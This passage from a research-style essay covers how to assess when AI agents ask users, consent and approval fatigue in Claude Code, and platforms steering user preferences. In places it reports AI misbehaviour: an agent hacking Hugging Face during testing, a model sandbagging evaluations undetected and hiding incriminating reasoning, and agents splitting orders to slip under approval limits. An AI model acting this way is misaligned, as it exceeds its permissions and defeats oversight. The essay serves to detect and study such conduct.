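| The robot may judge if it is at least 95% sure, and must otherwise ask | 6 | 15 × 0.97 + 5 × 0.95 = 19.30 |

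The limited permission does best because the robot checks with her when her answer matters. But the robot measures its own confidence, so an overconfident robot would seldom check. A condition that other people can observe is safer. Clubic describes a user who lets ChatGPT pay a supplier's regular invoices below $5,000 without asking. The model must still stop if the supplier's bank details change, a common sign of fraud.

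### How carefully people approve

Coding agents provide useful data on how people respond to permission requests, although Anthropic published most of the figures below in support of its own product. Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

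A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, since most requests may deserve approval. Anthropic got better evidence from a controlled study of 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have been less careful.

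With these figures, an assessor can estimate how much an approval is worth as evidence. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 90% chance that a command was acceptable. If people approve 97% of acceptable commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, learning that the user approved it raises this to

0.9 × 0.97 / (0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.864) = 0.91

The two rates come from different groups of people, so this is only a rough guide. But one click among many is clearly weak evidence that the user understood the request.

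Approval of a whole plan is better evidence of consent than approval of an individual request. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may read plans more carefully or find more in them to disagree with, but either way they approve plans less automatically.

Many users stop reviewing individual requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets Claude Code run certain shell commands without asking. About 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A rule can also allow more than it appears to. For example, a rule that lets Claude Code run any Python program lets it do almost anything on the computer, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Auto mode does not apply rules that broad.

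Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The two groups of users may have been doing different kinds of work, which could explain part of the gap. Even if auto mode is the better safeguard, a classifier can't consent for the user. It is still her decision whether to move her meeting to a video call, even though the change would destroy no data and leak no secrets.

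### Wording, defaults and timing

An agent can get a yes through its choice of words without saying anything false. The robot could ask, "May I use my judgement so that you can finish lunch in peace?" or "I'm 60% sure you want this at home. May I go without checking?" Both are requests for the same permission, but only the second includes the figure she needs. An assessor should record the exact wording and, if possible, try both versions on other users. If far fewer people agree to the second, people probably agree to the first because it leaves the figure out.

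A default lets an operator go ahead without getting an answer. When Anthropic made auto mode standard on its individual and Team plans, people who had never chosen a setting received a notice, and their new sessions started in auto mode. People who had chosen another setting get a one-time question, described in Anthropic's *Permission modes*, and keep their setting if they decline. On Enterprise plans, auto mode at first stayed off unless someone turned it on. Silence therefore led to auto mode for some customers and kept it off for others, and in neither case does it show what they wanted.

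Someone else may also make the choice, as when Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, set auto mode as the default for all 550 of its employees. The company was presumably entitled to do this, but its decision isn't evidence that any particular employee agreed. In some unattended runs with no setting chosen, Claude Code denies every action that needs approval unless someone has approved it in advance. Treating silence as refusal is safer when a wrong action would do more harm than a delay.

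The timing of a question can pressure the user to agree. If the robot moves her meeting first and then asks whether she minds, she can refuse only by troubling her colleagues a second time. It could also ask her about every street crossing, then ask for blanket permission once she is tired of answering. An assessor should look at the questions the robot asked before she agreed, and at whether her answers could have changed what it did.

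A person's earlier instruction may conflict with what she wants now. In another example from the new Spec, a user has asked ChatGPT to stop her ordering sweets on impulse. When she asks for a chocolate fondant, it checks with her once and places the order if she confirms. If she asks for cupcakes for her child's class, it doesn't check, presumably because she wasn't worried about that kind of order.

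### People nobody asked

Even if the user agrees to a video call, her colleagues haven't agreed, and an agent acting for her has no more authority over them than she has. It can propose the change but can't accept it for them.

Nobody can get consent from everyone an action affects. The robot would have to consult every pedestrian before leaving the shop. A more workable standard requires consent when an action interferes with something other people have a claim to, such as their property, their private information or an arrangement they have made. An agent can often avoid needing consent. In one of the Spec's examples, ChatGPT knows that a user's friend Leo recently stopped drinking, and it writes a birthday invitation to ramen and mini-golf without mentioning his sobriety.

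Other organisations can be bystanders too. Suppose the robot could break into the email system of the user's employer and read a message in which she says where she wants the parcel. If the break-in carries a penalty of 0.01, its value to the robot is 0.99, which is higher than the value of ASK. The break-in also reduces uncertainty honestly. The expected probability of "home" stays at 0.6, and the break-in loses its value if the robot can't read the message. The user can still have the parcel at either address. The break-in therefore passes the tests for shifted answers, changed outcomes and closed-off choices, but it fails on consent because neither she nor her employer gave the robot access.

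Real agents have also entered systems without permission. According to CNA, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. CNA presents the case as an example of how advanced models can break rules or bypass safeguards while pursuing goals people gave them. Being given a goal doesn't make a break-in legitimate. OpenAI could authorise a test only on its own systems, and the agent needed Hugging Face's permission to enter that company's systems. A top-level rule in the new Spec requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when a task looks like a test, unless explicitly instructed otherwise.

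### The five actions

For the delivery robot, the assessor looks for an actual agreement behind each action:

| Action | Who agreed, and to what | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| ASK | The user, to one address | Nothing, if the robot worded the question fairly |
| DETOUR | Nobody | Her agreement to go without a chance to correct the robot |
| REARRANGE | Her colleagues, to a video call | Her own agreement, and the real reason for the change |
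| BLANKET PERMISSION | The user, to whatever the robot judges best | The 60% figure, and a point at which the robot must come back |
| HOLD | Nobody | Her agreement to the delay |

ASK passes this test for both the reading lamp and the printer paper. Her consent doesn't depend on whether she already had an answer, so the test applies to rulings without the difficulties an assessor faces when treating them as information.

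REARRANGE may leave a convincing record of consent, because every colleague accepted the new invitation. But they probably thought the user wanted the change. If the robot sent the invitation in her name without telling her, they accepted it under a false belief, and nobody asked the person whose parcel it was.

BLANKET PERMISSION fails because the robot didn't give the user the information she needed, even though she was entitled to agree. The robot could fix this by telling her the figure and checking with her again whenever it is less than 95% sure. If she heard the figure and still preferred not to be disturbed, her permission would be valid, and the robot would be entitled to stop asking.

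Nobody agreed to HOLD either, but she can end the delay by speaking, and an agent without permission to act usually has to wait. These reasons excuse HOLD only while waiting keeps her choice open.

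## Running the tests on a deployed agent

The delivery robot is easy to assess because its objective, its probabilities and the cost of each action are known. Someone assessing a deployed agent usually has only a record of what it did, perhaps with the reasoning it wrote. Even that record can be incomplete. The *Claude Code* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of deployed agents, notes that users see a summary of the coding agent's reasoning and a list of the tasks it is working on.

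An assessor can learn more by experiment if the operator lets her run a copy of the agent. She can give the copy pairs of tasks that differ in only one respect and see whether its behaviour changes.

### Building matched tasks

One way to build a pair is to start with a complete request and remove a piece of it. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, did this for research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. To find out what people leave out, they compared the first and last versions of 203 requests that three junior researchers had made to such an agent. The last version added something in 176 cases, most often a limit on the question's scope. They then had a model remove the same kinds of detail from test questions, and checked the results by hand. Another model, asked to tell the generated requests from ones people had written, was right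 only 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another.

The assessor also needs to know whether the missing information matters. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LHAW* by running agents several times on each incomplete task. If every run failed, the missing information was critical. If the results varied, the agents were guessing, and if every run succeeded, they could infer what was missing. Pu and colleagues also discarded tasks that the deletion had turned into a different but complete request. For example, "Find me all users" is a clear instruction even if the original asked only for users aged 18 to 34.

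This sorting requires a known right result. The reading lamp has none, so the assessor can only check whether repeated runs leave the lamp in different places.

She should also keep the amount of background material the same in both versions. Su and Cardie found that models asked even fewer clarifying questions when the prompt included retrieved passages, so an extra document in one version could itself change the agent's behaviour.

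### Changing what a question costs

A robot that cares only where the parcel ends up moves the user's meeting (REARRANGE), because the penalty for this is 0.02 and the penalty for asking is 0.05. If it is only trying to minimise the penalty, it will switch to ASK once the penalty for asking falls below 0.02. A robot that avoids answers won't ask even when there is no penalty. The best-guess robot, which counts only a home delivery as success, scores asking without a penalty at 0.60 and REARRANGE at 0.98, so it would need a reward of more than 0.38 to ask.

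Language-model agents don't come with a price for each action, so the assessor has to make asking more or less of a burden. Pu and colleagues did this by changing what an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told about its user:

| What the agent was told about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Rise in average score from being able to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting beside it to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |
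| Working on other things, but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Very busy, not to be disturbed over details | 124 | 16.7 points |

The agent responded to the cost of asking, as an economising agent would. But the notes also contained instructions. The first was not to guess, and the last was to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. Some of the drop from 266 to 124 therefore comes from the agent following these instructions.

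A cleaner design would keep the instructions the same and change the burden itself, for instance by having the simulated user reply within seconds in one version and after two hours in the other. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes a suitable task, in which an agent has to choose the cheapest supplier that can deliver in time but doesn't know the deadline. The experiment varies how available the person is and how much effort it takes to search the files for the deadline. Varying both is sensible because an agent may skip the question only because it can look up the answer. The agents in that study followed fixed policies for when to ask, so it offers a design to copy but no evidence about what models choose to do.

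### Changing the reply the agent expects

An agent can also avoid some answers and welcome others. To detect this, the assessor changes which reply the agent can predict. Suppose the drive to the office costs the robot an extra 0.20. In one version of the task the user's calendar makes the robot 90% sure she will say "home", and in the other it makes the robot 90% sure she will say "office":

| Likely reply | Expected reward without asking | Expected reward with a free question | Value of the answer |
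|---|---|---|---|
| "Home" | 0.90 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98 | 0.08 |
| "Office" | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.70 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82 | 0.12 |

A robot that values information correctly would give up 0.05 to ask in either version. It has slightly more reason to ask when it expects the inconvenient reply, because asking might spare it the drive. A robot that asks only when "home" is likely shows the opposite pattern, which is the warning sign. Similarly, a coding agent might ask permission to delete a failing test only when the user's earlier messages suggest she will agree.

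The assessor should lock the user's calendar against changes for this comparison. Otherwise, even an economising robot would move the meeting when it expected "office", since 0.98 is higher than 0.82. She should also make home the longer drive in half of the tasks, in case the agent has a habit of asking about offices. With 200 runs of each version, she could reliably tell a difference in the rate of asking from chance only if it were about 10 percentage points or more.

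A tester can have the simulated user give the reply the robot considers unlikely. If the robot expected "home" and the user says "office", it should go to the office. A robot that rephrases the question and asks again may be trying to get an answer it prefers, though it may also have a good reason to check a surprising reply.

### Settling the question in advance

The third comparison removes the ambiguity. The user gives the address when she places the order, and the assessor checks whether the robot still moves her meeting. If the two drives carry the same penalty, the robot now has no reason to move it, because delivering to that address is worth 1.00 and REARRANGE is still worth 0.98.

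The assessor should run this test with both addresses. If the rearranging stops whichever address the user names, the open question was prompting it. If it continues only when she names the office, and the office is the longer drive, the robot knows what she wants and is overriding it to save itself trouble, which is a different fault. If it continues in both cases, something else explains it, such as an operator's instruction to keep visitors out of the office.

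### Three imaginary agents

The figures in this table are invented to illustrate how the results might look. In the third and fourth rows, asking is free and the calendar is locked. In the last two rows, asking has its usual cost and both drives cost the same.

| Share of runs in which the agent... | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| asks, at the ordinary cost | 4% | 3% | 55% |
| asks, when asking is free | 93% | 5% | 58% |
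| asks, when it expects the convenient reply | 94% | 4% | 91% |
| asks, when it expects the inconvenient reply | 96% | 3% | 8% |
| moves the meeting, with the address unknown | 92% | 95% | 41% |
| moves the meeting, with the address given | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Agent A skips questions to save effort. The user still loses a meeting she cared about, but the developer can fix this by making it easier for the agent to ask or by adding the meeting to its objectives. Agent B avoids answers. Its refusal to ask, taken alone, might just be a habit, but it also moves the meeting only when the address is unknown, and an agent that hadn't noticed the question would have no reason to do that.

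At the ordinary cost of asking, Agent C asks far more often than the others, so an assessor who counted questions would rank it first. But it asks when it expects an answer that suits it. Its developer should examine how it turns a reply into an objective. The table can't show that process, because behaviour alone is never enough to identify it.

### What the logs can show

An outside assessor may be unable to run the agent and have to work from its logs. The simplest measure is the share of open value questions that the agent asked about. Suppose 40 of 100 requests each left one value question open. One agent asked 50 questions in total but raised only 10 of the 40 open value questions, or 25%. Another asked 30 questions and raised 28 of the 40, or 70%.

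Raw question counts can be misleading in practice too. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask about missing details in software tasks. The model matched GPT-5's success rate while asking an average of 3.0 questions per task, compared with GPT-5's 5.1, and performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions rose. How often models ask also varies widely. On incomplete software repair tasks, Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 81% of runs, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked any.

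Another sign is a change of plan just before a required check. Suppose a purchasing agent needs approval for anything above $500. Its task list includes "order chairs, $600", but just before ordering, it replaces this entry with two $300 orders. A single case may have an innocent explanation, such as stock in two warehouses. The assessor should compare how often the agent revises its plan just before a check with how often it does so elsewhere, and see whether its purchases cluster just under the limit.

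Some products deliberately make an agent change its plan after a block. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, does this with a classifier much like the one in Claude Code's auto mode. The assessor has to check whether the new plan removed the risk or only the need for approval.

The log may also contain forks, where the agent could reasonably have gone more than one way and made an assumption. Wen and colleagues sorted runs by whether the agent asked, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no sign of noticing a gap. A model did most of the sorting and agreed closely with people on a sample of 192 responses (kappa 0.92). When the researchers removed every kind of detail from one set of questions, GPT-5.4 asked in 18.1% of runs, stated an assumption in 7.6% and showed no awareness of a gap in 74.3%. DR Tulu, a small model trained for research, asked in 0.2%.

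Across the agents and test sets, scores against the original request fell by 26% to 65%, but there was no significant fall in how often the cited sources supported the claims. Checking the citations would therefore not have revealed that the agent had answered a different question. In three of four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports with no sign that the agent had noticed a gap in the request, possibly because agents mention only the larger gaps.

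Wen and colleagues also traced where the words in each search came from. When details were missing, more of the words were absent from the user's request, earlier searches and everything the agent had read. A rise in such words suggests that the agent is filling the gap from its training. This measure has the advantage of not depending on the agent's own account, whereas the agents in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) report how uncertain they are at every step. An assessor could search those reports for steps where the agent was highly uncertain but didn't go on to ask a question. Low reported uncertainty is weak evidence, though, because it comes from the agent being assessed.

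Forks are hard to see because a log records only the path the agent took. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets will cost for a class. She checks the price against the website and finds it correct, but she has to pay extra at the entrance because the agent had assumed that every pupil lived in the state. Nothing in the log is false, and she doesn't know to look for an assumption.

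One proposed remedy is to show people the paths the agent didn't take. In a study of this approach, 48 people saw either one extreme result from a data analysis or several results from different defensible methods. Those who saw several gave the extreme ones much less weight. When asked what they would try next, only six people named a specific alternative method or variable, so people reading a log will probably miss most of the alternatives unless someone lists them. Showing three alternatives brought most of the benefit of showing nine, with less effort. Expert analysts supplied the alternatives in this study, and an agent that lists its own could leave out the one that matters.

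### How often agents stop and users step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best field data on asking, and covers Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it also stopped more often than users interrupted it. New users interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops. Experienced users were still more likely to let it run without approving each action.

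| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
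| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

These are only the most common reasons. The top row on the left probably includes many value questions, since a choice between approaches often depends on what the user cares about. The top row on the right is a rough guide to questions the agent should have asked, because some of those corrections must be about things it could have checked first.

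The data can't show how many open questions the agent passed over. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as a planning mode may affect how often it asks. Claude also classified the sessions, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them. For agents that other companies build on its models, Anthropic sees individual actions but can't reliably link them into sessions. Anyone assessing such an agent needs the operator's logs, because an open question is visible only in the steps around it.

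Cursor reports that its automatic review mode interrupted the user at least once in about 7% of chats. Those interruptions come from a safety classifier, so they are closer to permission requests than to questions about what the user wants. The two companies' rates therefore aren't comparable.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose an assessor combines these signs into a test that catches 90% of steering episodes and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 1% of episodes involve steering, then in 10,000 episodes:

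| | Steering | No steering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged episodes are real, or about 15%, so an operator who disciplined or retrained an agent because of one flag would usually be wrong. Reviewing the flags would also take a lot of work. A later Anthropic study used about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, and at these rates a set of that size would produce 23,400 flags, 3,600 of them real.

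Reducing false alarms helps more than catching more cases. If the test flagged only 1% of episodes without steering, about 48% of its flags would be real. If it caught every case of steering but still flagged 5% of episodes without it, only about 17% would be. The assessor can also test a narrower group of episodes, those in which a value question was open, the agent could have asked, and it gave something up to avoid asking. Steering might occur in 10% of these, in which case about two-thirds of the original test's flags would be real.

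Applying a second test with the same error rates to the flagged episodes would raise the share of real cases from 15% to 77% if its errors were independent of the first test's, but they seldom will be. For example, both tests could wrongly flag a calendar assistant every time because it moves meetings all day for good reasons.

No one yet knows the true error rates either. The assessor can estimate them by planting episodes, some with an agent built to steer and some with one built to ask. The estimate of the false alarm rate has to be very accurate. Suppose a test catches 90% of steering episodes and has a 5% false alarm rate. If the agent steers in 1% of episodes, the test flags 5.85% of them all, which is the same share it would flag if the agent never steered and the false alarm rate were 5.85%.

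### Ways the tests can mislead

An agent may behave differently if it recognises a test, and a user who answers every question instantly, with no penalty for asking, looks rather like part of one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, reports that when researchers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. This doesn't show that the model does so unprompted.

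Realistic tasks reduce the problem. OpenAI also ran a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own internal coding tasks, and an operator could build matched pairs from old requests in the same way. The assessor can also look for comparisons that occur naturally. For example, users are easier to reach when they are at their desks, so an agent that weighs the effort of asking should ask more often then. If the laboratory copy responds to how easy it is to ask and the deployed agent doesn't, she should check that the two sets of tasks are alike and, if they are, doubt the laboratory result.

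Stated reasoning is also becoming less dependable as evidence. OpenAI reports that its newer model has more control than its predecessor over what it writes in its reasoning, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Most of the evidence comes from adversarial tests, and OpenAI found the model better behaved overall. Still, OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts fear a wider move to model designs whose reasoning people can't read at all.

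An assessor can still use the agent's reasoning. A line such as "she might say office, so I won't ask" is good evidence of avoidance, but the assessor learns very little from the absence of such a line. The three comparisons don't depend on the reasoning, which is their main advantage over reading logs.

Training can also produce an agent that only appears to ask. Li and colleagues' method includes a reward or penalty that depends on whether the training data label a query as ambiguous. This is a reasonable way to teach a model when to ask, and their separate reward for informative replies encourages useful questions. But a developer who used only the first reward could end up with an agent that asks whenever a request resembles the ambiguous ones in its training, then does what it would have done anyway.

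To catch this, the assessor can have the simulated user say "home" in half of the runs and "office" in the other half, keeping everything up to that point the same. An agent that uses the answer changes its destination, while one that asks only for show goes to the same place each time. Even agents that ask in order to use the answer sometimes fail to do so. In Pu and colleagues' study, a model that judged the runs found problems with how agents integrated the information in 7% to 15% of the runs with questions. The assessor should therefore do many runs and check whether the agent ignores one reply more often than the other.

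### What can be measured for each criterion

With experiments and good logs, an assessor can apply part of each criterion today:

| Criterion | Measurable now | Needs a human judge | No known measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information or altered outcome | Whether the agent asks when asking is cheap, and whether the reply changes what it does | Whether the wording was leading, and whether changing the outcome was part of the job | How far a question shaped an answer the person didn't yet have |
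| Choices closed off | What it would cost to undo the action, and whether anyone could have decided first | Which choices matter, and to whom | The loss of choices that nobody thought to list |
| Counterfactual endorsement | What users say about a described action before and after it, and how well a model predicts their replies | Whether the description was complete, and which version of the person should count | What someone would have thought without the agent's influence |
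| Consent | Who agreed, when, to what wording, and whether they withdrew | Whether they understood, felt free to refuse and had the authority | How much attention a person paid to one particular approval |

The second criterion is probably the easiest to start with. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample of nearly a million were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An assessor with little time could check those first, but she would miss the robot's detour, because the robot could turn back at any point until it made its delivery.

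Human judges should see the alternatives the agent had as well as the log, since they are unlikely to think of those alternatives unaided. At least two people should judge each case separately. If they often disagree about whether a question was leading, the assessor should report the disagreement with the result.

Measuring endorsement can change it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that users may not know their preferences, or may change them when someone asks. If an assessor asks a user at lunch how she would feel about a video call, the question may give her an opinion she didn't have, and her answer that evening will reflect it. With enough users, the assessor can ask one group before the action and a different group afterwards. Comparing the groups avoids asking anyone twice, but it doesn't show which individuals changed their minds.

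## Measuring steering across many users

Some steering is too weak to detect in a single episode. Suppose a company runs a fleet of delivery robots, and each customer starts out wanting her parcel at home 60% of the time. The robots ask before every delivery, because the answer adds 0.4 to a delivery's expected value and asking subtracts 0.05. But their screens always list "home" first, and each time a customer uses the list, the chance she will want her next parcel at home rises by 0.3 percentage points. After 117 deliveries, that chance passes 95%. The answer then adds less than 0.05, so the robots stop asking.

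Each of those questions was honest, and the robots followed every answer. To detect an effect of 0.3 percentage points by comparing single deliveries, an assessor would need more than 400,000 deliveries with each order of the list. She would do much better to compare customers. If the company had shown some customers the addresses in random order from the start, and those customers had stayed at 60%, about 30 customers in each group would usually be enough to show the difference after 117 deliveries each.

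By the end, the robots are right to be confident because their customers have become easier to predict. The assessor has to work out how much of the robots' predictive success comes from knowing the customers better and how much comes from having changed them.

### Learning and steering

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) uses the example of a video platform. The platform can learn which channels each viewer likes, or it can push viewers towards habits that are easier to predict and earn money from, for instance by recommending addictive videos. It can also reward creators for being consistent, which makes the popularity of their next video easier to predict.

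Write R(φ, θ) for the error of model θ on the population that exists while model φ is in use. If the platform replaces φ with θ, its error afterwards is

R(θ, θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)]

The first term is the new model's error on the old population, which the platform can reduce by learning. The bracket is the part of the error that changes because the population changed, which is where steering appears. Some invented figures show how this works:

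| Model | Population | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.30 |
| New | Old | 0.26 |
| New | The one the new model creates | 0.20 |

The formula gives 0.20 = 0.26 + (0.20 − 0.26). To see how much the platform learned, the assessor also needs the old model's error, 0.30, which the formula leaves out. The error fell by 0.10, with 0.04 from learning and 0.06 from steering. A platform that published only the fall from 0.30 to 0.20 would seem to understand its viewers much better than it does.

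The split between steering and the better model depends on the order of the comparison. Suppose the old model's error on the new population would have been 0.22. If the assessor counts the change in population first, steering accounts for 0.08 and the better model for only 0.02. She should choose the order before she sees the figures, or report the results for both orders.

She also has to rule out other causes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on predictions that influence what they predict, distinguishes changes caused by a model from outside changes such as an ageing population. A football tournament, for example, might make viewers easier to predict for a month. To measure that effect, the platform can keep a random group of viewers on the old model and run the new one on their data without showing them its recommendations. If the new model's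 error on that group is 0.23 during the tournament, the tournament accounts for 0.03 of the apparent steering and the new model for the other 0.03.

A platform can steer people without planning to. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls a model performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that result from using it. Repeated retraining on fresh data leads to such a model under certain mathematical conditions, one of which is that people's behaviour responds only weakly to changes in the model. The operator then finds nothing in the data that counts against the model, even if another would have led people to behave differently and made fewer errors. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber. A good fit to current behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the platform has found out what people wanted.

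### How much a company could steer

Performative power is how far an operator's choice of algorithm can change the behaviour of the people who use it. Let z(u) stand for what person u does now and z_f(u) for what she would do if the company took action f. Then

P = the largest value, over all available actions f, of (1 / number of people) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))], summed over all people u

E is an average over chance, and dist is whatever measure of difference the assessor has chosen.

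For the delivery company, she might use the share of parcels each customer sends home. Suppose listing "home" first would change this share by 0.30 for a third of customers and not at all for the rest, an average of 0.10. Moving "office" to a second screen would change it by 0.20 for everyone. If these are the company's only options, its performative power is 0.20. Measuring any single action gives a lower limit on performative power, because the definition takes the largest effect. Changes in opposite directions don't cancel out. An action that moves half the customers 0.20 towards home and the other half 0.20 towards the office doesn't change the overall share, but it still counts as 0.20.

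Hardt and colleagues prove that a company with little power has little to gain from steering. If it trains its model only on existing data, then once the model is in use,

its error ≤ the smallest error any model could achieve in use + 4 × L × P

L is the most that the error can change per unit of change in a person's data. If L is 1 and P is 0.01, a company that steers as well as possible can have an error at most 0.04 lower than a company that only learns. A company with a lot of power may still gain nothing from steering, because the changes it can bring about may not make people any easier to predict.

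The researchers also studied what gives a company power, using a simplified model of a market in which people change their behaviour to get a favourable decision from a classifier. People give up no more than the service is worth to them beyond their next-best alternative, so good alternatives reduce the company's power. Competition between two companies offering identical services can reduce each one's power to zero. If companies act together, their power adds up. A company has the most power when it is a monopoly and can tailor its decisions to each person. By this reasoning, an AI assistant that knows its user well and is difficult to replace would have considerable power, though the researchers did not build the model to describe assistants.

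### Measuring power from outside

An assessor can estimate a lower limit on a platform's performative power without seeing its code. Hardt and colleagues do this with display positions. Suppose a platform scores its items and puts the two highest-scoring ones in a top slot and a lower slot. A small change to the scores would swap them for every viewer. The average effect of the swap on clicks for the item that started on top can't be larger than the platform's performative power. To add up the effects this way, the assessor has to assume that what one viewer sees doesn't affect what another clicks on.

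Hardt and his co-authors applied this to a 2015 study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam, who had compared adverts that scored just above or just below the cut-off for the top slot. The top slot brought 0.0048 more clicks per impression (each time an advert appeared), so performative power was at least 0.0048. That is 21% more than the lower slot's rate of about 0.0233, but only one extra click for every 208 impressions. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, as a demonstration that published data can be enough to make one.

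Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, ran an experiment to measure how many clicks a search engine redirects when it changes how it displays results. Their question came from a competition case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 because Google had moved rival shopping-comparison services down its results and given its own service prominent boxes.

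The researchers wrote a browser extension that rearranged search pages in about 40 milliseconds, before the user saw them. For each search, it chose at random whether to leave the page unchanged, swap two results, or hide adverts and shopping boxes. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, nearly all of them on Google. The researchers discarded data from each person's first four days, when participants were most likely to be conscious of taking part. In an early trial, users gave no sign of noticing the changes.

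Swapping the top two results on Google cut the first result's share of clicks from 43% to 24%, a loss of 19 percentage points or 44% of its clicks. Swapping it with the third result cost it more than half. On pages where Google showed a shopping box, moving the first result down and adding a box or adverts together cost it more clicks than either change alone:

| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the first result |
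|---|---|
| Adding the shopping box | 23% |
| Adding the box and adverts | 44% |
| Adding the box and moving the result down one place | 53% |
| Adding the box and adverts and moving the result down one place | 66% |

The extension never added anything to a page, so these figures come from comparing pages with and without elements it had hidden. They also apply only to the 3.2% of events in which a box appeared.

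Whichever result came first got the most clicks in every order the researchers tried, so clicks collected under any one order would seem to confirm that it was the right one. But Google's first result did better in the top place than other results moved there, so its ranking also reflected something about what people were looking for. The clicks contained evidence of both learning and steering, and only the random swaps could separate them.

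Mendler-Dünner and colleagues then estimate how much of a shopping site's traffic Google could redirect. They suppose that 80% of the site's visitors come from Google, and that 70% of those come while the site is among the top two results. They take 66% as the loss for the first result and assume a somewhat smaller effect for the second, which they allow for by multiplying by 0.8:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 0.30

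Google could then redirect about 30% of the site's traffic. This is a thought experiment, and the researchers recruited participants through personal contacts and email, so neither the 30% nor the 66% describes search users in general.

An assessor could use the same design for an AI assistant that recommends three suppliers, by shuffling them before the user sees the list. To catch the delivery robots, though, she would have to measure lasting changes in what people want, which means assigning each person to one arrangement for the whole study. The extension chose a new arrangement for every search, assuming that one search doesn't affect the next. That works for measuring an immediate effect on clicks, but it can't detect an effect that builds up over 117 deliveries.

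### Whether systems use this power

These experiments measure what a platform could do, but a powerful platform may not use its power. Two older studies looked at whether training leads a system to exploit its influence on people.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) presents small tests for learning systems that are supposed to ignore their effects on their own future data. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. The agent's objective is to maximise only its current reward, so it should never cooperate. If it does, the training method has led it to give up reward now to change its later circumstances.

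Most ordinary learning methods passed the test. Many agents failed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The reward was the same, but learners that happened to cooperate did better over time, so they were kept. Larger populations and more frequent selection made failure more likely. Q-learning, a simpler method, failed even without this selection. In three of five runs, its agents cooperated 80% to 90% of the time.

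Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic and also affected how likely readers of that type were to return. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. This extra change appeared only with recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. Less accurate ones changed readers' interests less than recommenders trained the ordinary way did. Recommendations always change readers in this simulation, so the result shows only that the choice of training method can make the change larger.

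A remedy called context swapping keeps moving each learner to a different copy of its environment, so any change a learner makes benefits another learner instead. In the small tests, this reduced failures almost to the ordinary level, except in some cases with few learners and very frequent selection. It didn't work well on the simulated news site.

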